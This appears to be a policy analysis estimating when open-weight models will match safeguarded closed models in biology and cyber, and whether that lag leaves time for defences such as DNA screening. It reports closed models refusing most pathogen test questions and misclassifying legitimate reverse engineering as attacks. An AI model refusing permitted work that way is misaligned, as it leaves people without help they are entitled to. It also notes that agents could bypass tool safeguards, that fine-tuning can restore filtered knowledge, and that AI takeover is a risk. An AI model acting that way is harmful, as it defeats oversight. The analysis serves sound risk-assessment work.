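The obvious check would be to give Opus 4 and the open-weight models the same biology questions. SecureBio has tested Opus 4, but the model refused to answer more than half of the questions on the molecular biology test and more than 90% of those on the human pathogen test. On the questions it answered, it scored higher than GPT-5.5.

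A score that excludes refused questions is hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 50 ordinary questions and 50 sensitive ones, and a model would get 80% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the sensitive ones right. It would score 60% on the whole test, but 80% if it refused every sensitive question and only the rest counted. Opus 4's pathogen score leaves out over 90% of the questions, so it is very weak evidence of how well the model could have answered the full set.

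GPT-5.5 is a better reference point, because OpenAI treated it as High in biology and it hardly refused anything in these tests. SecureBio assessed a pre-release version in April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filter turned off. The table compares its scores with the best open-weight scores Reflection AI recorded that summer.

| SecureBio test (scores in %) | GPT-5.5 | Best open-weight model |
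|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 56.2 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) |
| Human pathogens | 64.7 | 61 (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | 53.2 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) |

The comparison is rough because SecureBio revised the human pathogen test in July, between the two sets of results, and the two groups differed in how they ran the models and marked some of the answers. The table leaves out virology because GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% includes questions with images, which Reflection did not use. Even so, the best open-weight models of summer 2026 seem to have been within about five points of a safeguarded model that was only a few months old.

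GPT-5.5 also scored higher on the full virology test than any other model SecureBio had tested. If open-weight models are close to GPT-5.5, they have probably passed the safeguarded models of mid-2025.

World-Class Biology is the main reason for doubt. Newer closed models do not always score higher on it. GPT-5.5 scored below both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 after SecureBio corrected their scores for refusals. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reportedly scored 54.8% on an earlier run. Kimi K3 may therefore still have been behind a closed model 15 months older that OpenAI had judged to be below High.

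SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2, which The Next Web reported, and RAND's study of open-weight models both suggest that open-weight models have matched the first systems given heightened biological safeguards. At least one very likely did so on most written biology tests by the summer of 2026. It is much less certain that one did so within the projected windows, which ended in March and May, because the comparable scores all come from later. It is also unclear whether open-weight models match those systems on the developers' private tests or in providing practical help in a laboratory.

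SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard, for which it says it runs every model with identical settings and combines the results into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as Epoch's general index. If the dashboard covers enough open-weight models, researchers could use it to measure L for biology directly, though refusals by closed models would still be a problem.

The date may be much earlier if the test is when an open-weight developer would have had to make the same decision as Anthropic. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models it tested needed stronger protections in biology and chemistry, and its sample included open-weight models. Its tests and risk zones differed from Anthropic's, but a developer who applied the same precautionary reasoning might have withheld weights within two months of Opus 4's release.

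### Projecting from Claude Mythos 5

In its system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged the model to be below CB-2, the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

A lag of 4 to 10 months from that date gives a range of 9 October 2026 to 9 April 2027. A three-month lag, as in Epoch's 2025 estimate, would give September 2026, and the slow case of 14 months would give August 2027. These dates illustrate the method, and treating them as a forecast would mean relying entirely on the same borrowed lag.

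The choice of threshold moves the answer even more than the lag does:

| What the open-weight model has to match | Starting date | Projected match (4 to 10 months) |
|---|---|---|
| The level at which Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 | May 2025 (Opus 4) | September 2025 to March 2026 |
| Significant help for well-resourced actors | June 2026 (Mythos 5) | October 2026 to April 2027 |
| CB-2, on a literal reading | April 2026 at the latest | August 2026 to February 2027 at the latest |
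| CB-2, as Anthropic applies it | No confirmed crossing | No date |

The two rows for CB-2 differ because Anthropic does not apply the threshold literally, as it explained when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. If the threshold is read literally, one could reasonably expect a downloadable CB-2 model by early 2027. Under Anthropic's interpretation, there is no date yet from which to count the lags. If a developer announced in March 2027 that a model had crossed the threshold, the same lags would suggest a downloadable one between July 2027 and January 2028.

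This projection will be harder to check than the first. Open-weight models already beat experts on the written tests, so a few more points would be little evidence of whether they could help a well-funded team with months of research. Two SecureBio tests come closer to measuring that. ABC-Bench covers computer-based design and laboratory automation, and ABLE has nine tasks in which a model plans a protein design project and carries out parts of it with specialised software.

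GPT-5.5 did well on ABC-Bench but refused so many ABLE tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. An open-weight model that answered every task would produce a result that is easier to interpret, but there would be no reliable closed-model score to compare it with.

### What could bring the date forward

Distillation could shorten the lag by letting a developer train on a stronger closed model's answers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested Z.ai may have made GLM-5.2 partly by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The claim is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. GPT-5.5 came out about two months before GLM-5.2, so Z.ai would have had little time to distill it.

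Even if the claim is true, the effect on biology could be small. The Decoder suggests that classifiers keep advanced hacking skills from spreading by distillation. The same should be true of biology, because Anthropic and OpenAI also block the most sensitive biology.

But much practical biology is too ordinary to block, and few of the novices in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio seemed to have trouble with the safeguards. Distillation could also transfer general reasoning and skill with tools to an open-weight model, and its developer could add the biology from published papers.

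Cheaper training would let more companies reach a given level of capability. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Clark. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts GLM-5.3 at 320 billion, about a ninth as many. Yet GLM-5.3 was well ahead on exploit development after Z.ai improved its post-training.

It is less clear that biological capability would get cheaper in the same way. Models can practice exploit development because a computer can check each attempt, but rare biological facts have to be stored in the weights. Kimi K3 had the best open-weight score on World-Class Biology, as one would expect if larger models hold more of that knowledge, though one model doesn't prove it.

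**Specialised biological models** have often had no lag, because their makers published them from the start. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* describes RFdiffusion3, a protein design tool that the University of Washington open-sourced in December 2025. It combines abilities that used to require several models, and it runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. Most uses of such a tool are medical or scientific.

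These models usually need an expert to run them, but agents that operate biological tools could reduce that need. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how an agent could choose a suitable tool, prepare the input, fix errors and interpret the output. The agent would only have to make existing tools easier to use, without advancing biology itself.

Access to free software could make an open-weight model more useful than its own test scores suggest. Suppose an open-weight model is slightly worse at protein design than a closed model but refuses no requests, while the closed model refuses most sensitive ones. If both can run the same software, and that software does the hardest part of the work, the open-weight model may help a malicious user more.

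The Frontier Model Forum also warns that agents might recreate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open code, or bypass the tool's built-in safeguards. Keeping the best biological tools private might therefore delay misuse for less time than it appears to.

NTI considers it a significant constraint that AI can do more on a computer than in a physical laboratory. This limit applies to every model, since even an agent with excellent design software needs a person or a machine to do the experiments.

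### What could delay it

Developers could stop publishing their best weights. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was too short to change these projections, but governments could impose longer ones. Özcan and colleagues wrote that the Chinese government might restrict releases to protect national interests. They also thought the United States might encourage openness only up to a certain capability level and treat stronger models as national security assets.

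If only one company delayed its release, open-weight models would still match safeguarded systems at about the same time, because the date depends on when the first capable developer publishes. GLM-5.2, Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from three different companies and scored within about five points of one another on Reflection's virology questions. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, people could have downloaded a model nearly as good at virology from one of the others. Most of the leading open-weight developers would have to hold back at the same time to move the date by many months.

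Closed developers also withhold models, which affects the projection. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026), a newsletter on biology and AI, reports that OpenAI has given GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to partners working on biodefence. Without access to a model, competitors can't distil it and outside testers can't tell when another model has caught up with it. Closed models may therefore be further ahead of open-weight models in biology than public tests show.

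Training data could also become a larger obstacle if open-weight developers filtered hazardous biology out of it, as O'Brien and colleagues did in Deep Ignorance. Their models could then match closed ones on general tests but stay well behind on dangerous subjects. This would be the most direct way to lengthen the lag in biology without slowing progress in other areas. But few developers report how much they filter, and the scores above suggest that the leading ones have not removed most virology. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that fine-tuning can partly restore what a filter removed.

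NTI expects a shortage of good biological data to widen the gap between open and proprietary AI. Researchers still collect most data to answer particular scientific questions rather than to train better models. A company that runs its own experiments, or buys a firm that does, can train on results that nobody else has. An open-weight developer can copy a training method from a paper, but it would have to repeat the experiments to get the same data.

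Limits on chips should slow training, particularly for a model as large as Kimi K3, but it is hard to tell from outside by how much. According to The Decoder, US science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which fall under American export controls. If he is right, the controls constrained Moonshot less than Washington intended, and Kimi K3 is little evidence of what a Chinese developer could do without such chips. If he is wrong, Moonshot built a near-frontier model with weaker hardware, which would suggest that the limits cause only a modest delay.

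An unusually large jump by a closed developer could upset the projection more than any of these. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* gives the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier as about 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Suppose open-weight models gain a steady 15 points a year. They would need

8 / 15 × 12 ≈ 6.4 months

to reach the level of the closed frontier. If a closed developer first released a model another 8 points higher, open-weight models would need nearly 13 months to reach it, even though they had not slowed down at all. A projection with a fixed lag of four months would be wrong by nine.

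Something like this may have happened in cyber in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploit development by the end of August, so the wait was short for that skill. Nobody has shown the same for biology, and it isn't clear that the April models jumped as far there.

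### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of the general lag have been fairly accurate. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI found in 2024 that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind closed models, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. Epoch later estimated the average lag at about three months in 2025 and four in 2026, although its methods differed.

The direction was right, but the 2024 range would have been little use for planning. Applied to Claude Opus 4, it gives a range of October 2025 to March 2027.

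Forecasts of biological thresholds are harder to score. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross that threshold soon. Three months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High. This is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate, because OpenAI both made the prediction and decided when it had come true, and it made that decision as a precaution.

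*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, described an AI in late 2025 that could substantially help terrorists design bioweapons. By then, several developers could no longer rule this out for their own models. The Active Site trial found that mid-2025 models gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory, but it did not test whether they helped people with more skill, which the scenario's wording would cover. A reader could therefore count the forecast as right, premature or still open.

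Forecasters have also been slow to notice what models could already do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biology experts how likely a human-caused biological catastrophe would be if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. Under that condition, their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. For superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, it rose from 0.38% to 0.7%. The question described a hypothetical future, but o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions chosen to fit their specialities.

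No published forecast seems to give a date and a named test for when open-weight models will match a particular closed model in biology. NTI's expectation of a widening divide comes closest, and it is contrary to the trend in general ability. Both could be true if open-weight models keep up on public knowledge while companies with their own laboratories pull ahead because of data that only they have.

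## How long a lag would have to be to protect people

If an open-weight model matches a dangerous closed one after seven months, those months protect people only if somebody uses them to prepare. The lag is long enough if

L ≥ N + D

where L is the diffusion lag, N the time between the capability's first appearance in a closed model and the moment people notice it, and D the time they then need to put defences in place. If N is one month and D is five, a lag of six months is just enough. With a lag of four months, anyone could use the capability for two months before the defences were ready.

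N can be long. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that a developer that doesn't test rigorously may miss a dangerous capability, which is then discovered only after many people have the model. N can also be negative. Almost four weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that the model might have Critical cyber ability, which gave defenders about an extra month. If people correctly forecast a capability three months ahead, a defence that takes nine months needs a lag of only six months.

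Defences usually arrive gradually, so a lag that fails the condition can still prevent some harm.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, securing weights and adding safeguards. Toner agrees that an attack with AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but she thinks an indefinite ban on access would fail because a capability gets much cheaper to reproduce once somebody has achieved it.

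She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who owned land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

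Pilz and colleagues had already described why costs fall and who benefits. They write a model's performance p as

p = f(i)

where i is the money spent on computing for training, and f improves over time as chips get cheaper and training methods get better. This has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less each year, so more groups can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more each year, so the biggest spenders keep moving ahead.

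Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better methods halved the computing needed for that kind of task about every nine months, and the computing available per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these rates would halve the cost every six and a half months and cut it tenfold in about 22 months. The rates come from older chips and image recognition, so they are more useful for showing how costs fall than for predicting the cost of a 2026 language model.

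The leading developers can therefore stay ahead permanently, even though others always catch up on any one capability. Others catch up sooner if somebody publishes the weights, because they then don't have to train anything.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by having developers delay open releases of new capabilities and researchers get better at forecasting them. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She also admits that a buffer could be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly made already public models much better at hacking.

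*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling the spread of advanced AI becomes less practical as more developers build it, so more work should go into reducing the harm from whatever has already spread.

### Cyber: finding and patching flaws

AISI describes its lag of 4 to 7 months as "preparation time" for defenders who can use the best closed models. In one real case within that range, Anthropic gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which is similarly good at building exploits, on 28 August. N was close to zero for those defenders, so they had over four months to prepare.

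They had to find flaws, write fixes, release the fixes and get users to install them. AISI doesn't estimate how long that takes, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose finding a flaw takes a month, fixing it and releasing an update takes another, and half of the remaining machines install the update each month after that. With a million machines at the start:

| Lag | Months of updating | Machines still exposed when the lag ends |
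|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 250,000 |
| 7 months | 5 | About 31,000 |

Three more months would cut the number of exposed machines by a factor of eight, but neither lag protects everyone.

Defenders can fix a flaw quickly once they know about it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of a critical flaw in the SQLite database that only attackers had known about. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found it in July 2025, and the developers patched it before anyone exploited it.

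The number of flaws may be the harder problem. Woodward and Rogoyski think AI may be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If researchers report 100 flaws a month and a software team can fix 60, the team has 160 unfixed flaws after four months and 280 after seven. A longer lag lets the team fix more flaws, but the backlog keeps growing until the team gets faster or the reports slow down.

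Serious flaws in very widely used software were only just coming to light in October 2026, six months after the release of Mythos Preview, which suggests that defenders were still far from finished. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reports that governments and companies around the world rushed to patch two critical flaws that AI had helped to find. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* adds that the UK government took some websites offline as a precaution because of flaws in PHP, a common language for building them. Nobody had reported a successful attack at that point.

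D is longest for what Woodward and Rogoyski call trailing-edge organisations, which have little money and run old systems. An extra three months won't much help a hospital that can't replace an outdated machine for three years. But the AI-assisted attacks seen so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software, which organisations can fix now without help from a new model.

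The UK has started to pay for faster defences. According to Eastern Eye, the government will spend £60 million on a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million on a centre that looks for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Eastern Eye gives no start date for either.

### Biology: RAND's four layers

Defences against a biological attack involve suppliers, laboratories, hospitals and often new laws, so most of them take longer than a software update. Steph Guerra is lead author of a strategy that RAND published in August 2026 and that she discusses in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). RAND's strategy has four layers:

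- Limit access to dangerous information, through model safeguards and vetted access.
- Keep attackers from getting the DNA or RNA they need.
- Detect misuse early, through real-time monitoring.
- Respond quickly to an attack and identify who did it, which may also deter people from trying.

Publishing a capable model's weights undermines the first layer, along with any monitoring that depends on seeing how people use the model. Protection then depends more on the other defences, so they should be in place before the lag ends. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state, against which early detection and attribution matter more.

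Guerra gave no timetable for the strategy. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, told Hindustan Times that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now".

### Biology: screening DNA orders

Many researchers order DNA online, and some now make it in their own labs with benchtop machines. Suppliers that screen orders check who the customer is and whether the sequence could be dangerous. Screening was largely voluntary in the United States until 5 November 2026, when the government issued a national policy.

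The policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, which must screen orders and customers. It takes effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, so the last stage should begin around 11 October 2027.

That schedule gives a rough value for N + D. The answer depends on which model started the clock:

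| Start of the clock | Policy issued | Fully phased in | Compared with a lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | After about 17 months | After about 29 months | 22 to 25 months too late |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | After about 5 months | After about 16 months | 9 to 12 months too late |

The phase-in alone takes about 11 months, which is longer than the whole lag. (The range of 4 to 7 months is again borrowed from cyber tests.)

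The US government's full effort took longer than the table shows, because it began before May 2025, with screening rules that Toner mentions in President Biden's earlier executive order on AI. However, the calculation may overstate the risk, because Anthropic had only failed to rule out a dangerous capability in Opus 4. If models that really can guide a novice to a weapon arrive later, the rules may be ready in time.

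Even when the policy is fully in force, it will leave gaps. The experts whom 王 cites list several:

- It covers only buyers with federal funding, and only in the United States.
- Suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them.
- It applies to new benchtop machines, while laboratories already own many older ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back but doesn't require it.
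- The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has not received enough money for the work.

Drew Endy of Stanford nonetheless calls the move from voluntary screening to verified screening real progress.

Congress could extend the screening requirement beyond federal grantees. A Senate bill introduced on 29 January 2026 would make all gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* says the text needed to close the gap already exists. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have asked Congress to act.

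Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, sees congressional gridlock as an obstacle. She also thinks foreign suppliers might start screening to keep their access to American customers, which would partly address the worry that the policy wouldn't affect suppliers outside the US.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets three goals for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen orders and customers, 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and attackers should be unable to tell which suppliers might let an order through. The third goal matters because, if the first were only just met, about a fifth of suppliers could still skip screening. An attacker with a list of those companies would order from one of them, while an attacker who had to pick at random would have a four in five chance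 of reaching a company that screens.

Some parts of screening can change quickly. A study in *Science* in October 2025 found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past suppliers' screening software in computer tests, though it did not show that the proteins would be dangerous. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that the screening companies shipped fixes before the study appeared. For a flaw like this, D is much closer to the time needed to patch software.

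It takes longer to agree on what the software should look for. Screening has mostly compared orders with known dangerous sequences, so it can miss a new sequence that does the same harm. A US standard was due to switch to screening by function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

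### Biology: detection and vaccines

The UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026, with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model credits. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, which appears to carry the government's own text, gives no opening date. The government has separately committed £65 million to biological surveillance and to countermeasures for priority pathogens.

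In June 2025 the UK announced a £1 billion National Biosecurity Centre to improve early warning and coordinate the response to outbreaks. Ngày Nay's *Chính phủ Anh đầu tư 1 tỷ bảng* reports that it should start work in the financial year 2033–34, at least seven and a half years after the announcement. Existing laboratories will do some of this work in the meantime, but no plausible diffusion lag would last until the new centre starts work.

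The UK supports the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat, according to HSToday's *UK to launch biothreats radar*. The 100 days start when someone identifies an outbreak, not when an AI company notices a capability, so a lag of 4 to 7 months isn't necessarily long enough just because it exceeds 100 days. The lag would have to be long enough to build the laboratories, factories and trial networks that can meet the goal.

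Even 100 days is a long time in an epidemic. If the number of infections doubled every week and nothing slowed the spread, it would grow by a factor of

2^(100/7) ≈ 20,000

before the vaccine was available. Ten cases would become about 200,000, and people would still have to be vaccinated. This is why Toner's list of defences also includes stockpiles of protective equipment, which people can use from the first day. Vaccines prepared in advance would help as well. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes an AI-designed vaccine from the University of Cambridge that aims to protect against whole families of viruses.

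### When a permanent lead helps defenders

If the leading developers always stay ahead, defenders with access to their models could in principle have better tools than an attacker with an open-weight model. Whether that keeps people safe depends on how well the better tools can counter attacks made with weaker ones.

A lag can help a lot in cyber security, because a company can scan its code with the best closed model before releasing the code and fix most of the vulnerabilities a weaker model would find later. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to have a second advantage, because they own enough computing power to run many more copies of a model at once. Defenders could therefore check far more code than an attacker, even if both had equally good models.

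The lead helps less if the fixes don't reach users. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox showed that GLM-5.3 could turn a published fix into an attack before users had received the update. A better model presumably did not help anyone during that interval.

Woodward and Rogoyski cite Rebecca Slayton's argument that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what it costs each side to build and run a capable organisation. She considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that an attacker needs to find only one way in while a defender has to guard everything. An intruder who gets through one weak point may still set off an alarm, and a company can shut down part of its network and restore its files.

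A contagious pathogen leaves much less room for recovery. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and defences stop each one with 99% probability. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If the targets are small businesses, the expected result is one hacked business, and the other 99 carry on. If the attackers are trying to start a pandemic, one success could affect everyone. (An attack on a power grid would be closer to the second case, so the difference between cyber and biology is not absolute.)

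Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. They also warn that a lead shrinks when a field reaches a performance ceiling, beyond which better models add little. Coaching a novice to make a known virus may have such a ceiling. Once an open-weight model can do it reliably, a closed model that is much better at biology doesn't make the open one less useful to an attacker.

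For capabilities that strongly favour the attacker, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread early, since adapting afterwards may not work.

### Whether open weights help the defence

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, the companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also wrote that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks.

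Hugging Face's experience that month supports them. Its staff turned to open-weight models to investigate the break-in because Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified their reverse engineering as an attempted attack. A company under attack may not have time to apply for special access.

A developer can also switch off a closed model without warning, which it can't do to a model people have downloaded. On 12 June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic couldn't quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used one returned on 1 July, 19 days later. A foreign defender who relied on it would have lost almost a sixth of a four-month lag.

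Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that he thought open weights were "at least as likely" to hinder work on safeguards as to help it, according to CBS News.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The net effect of an open release probably depends on who lacked a good model before it. A small hospital or a country without access to the best closed models gains a defensive tool from open weights. A large bank that already uses Mythos gains little, while criminals whom Anthropic would have banned gain a great deal.

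Vetted access could give defenders many of the same benefits without giving them to attackers, if it is quick and dependable. Developers can also make their filters block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic cut Fable 5's false blocks on ordinary biology questions by about 85% in August 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

The letter's argument is much weaker for biology, because a hospital can't use an open-weight model to make its patients immune the way a security team can use one to find and fix flaws in its own systems in an afternoon.

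### Greenblatt's estimate

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that open-weight models able to significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation. The baseline is a world in which only closed models have that ability and their safeguards work well.

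Most of the figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give

30,000,000 × 0.001 = 30,000

expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt says the range of possible death tolls has a long tail, which could account for the difference. He considers the estimate very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent bioterrorists there are, or whether one well-publicised attack would inspire others.

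A commenter compared this number with the average death toll from epidemics and pandemics, which is about 2.4 million people a year at today's population, based on records since 1900. Another 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%.

Greenblatt puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because it could lower the risk of AI systems escaping human control. Researchers outside the big companies could fine-tune the models freely and study their internals, and the public would better understand what AI can do.

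This conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous he thinks future AI is. He gives roughly a 30% chance of an AI takeover and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. Open release would therefore have to reduce the danger by only one part in 16,000 to make up for a year in which it caused 100,000 deaths. If he expected AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, the reduction would have to be more than 1%, and it is much harder to believe that a few extra research papers would achieve that.

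Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases, which he says would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thinks people who worry mainly about loss of control should not campaign against them. He would probably oppose open weights for models that could speed up AI research by about half, spread and survive on their own, or greatly accelerate bioweapons research. Open release would have smaller benefits if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

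Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year is about 8,000 a month. He thinks much better DNA screening could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that help experts design new weapons. On his figures, if no comparable model were already public, holding back the first one until good screening was in place would save thousands of lives in expectation for every month of delay.

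### The lag each domain needs

The sourced timetables differ too much for a single safe lag:

| Defence | Time needed | Would 4 to 7 months be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing known flaws in software that updates itself | Probably weeks to a few months | Often |
| Replacing old systems in poorly funded organisations | Probably years | No |
| US rules on DNA orders | 340 days after the policy was issued | No |
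| DNA screening by more than 80% of suppliers | Goal for 2030 | No |
| UK National Biosecurity Centre | Until 2033–34 | No |

(The two software rows are judgements, because the sources give no measured durations for them.)

For well-maintained software, the present lag is probably long enough to prevent a good deal of harm, and defenders could prevent more by installing updates faster. An extra month or two before a release like GLM-5.3's would have been useful.

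In biology, a delay of that size would make little difference to the slowest defences. The American screening rules alone would be in place in time only if open-weight models lagged Claude Mythos 5 by about 16 months, or Claude Opus 4 by about 29, and the rules will still not cover most private buyers. Developers are unlikely to stretch a lag of a few months to two years, so governments would have to start building biological defences well before a closed model shows the capability.

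Toner doesn't extend her argument to AI systems that escape human control. People have long experience of adapting to new weapons, but they have never lived with machines more capable than themselves. No defence against loss of control has been tested, so there is no value of D to put into the condition.
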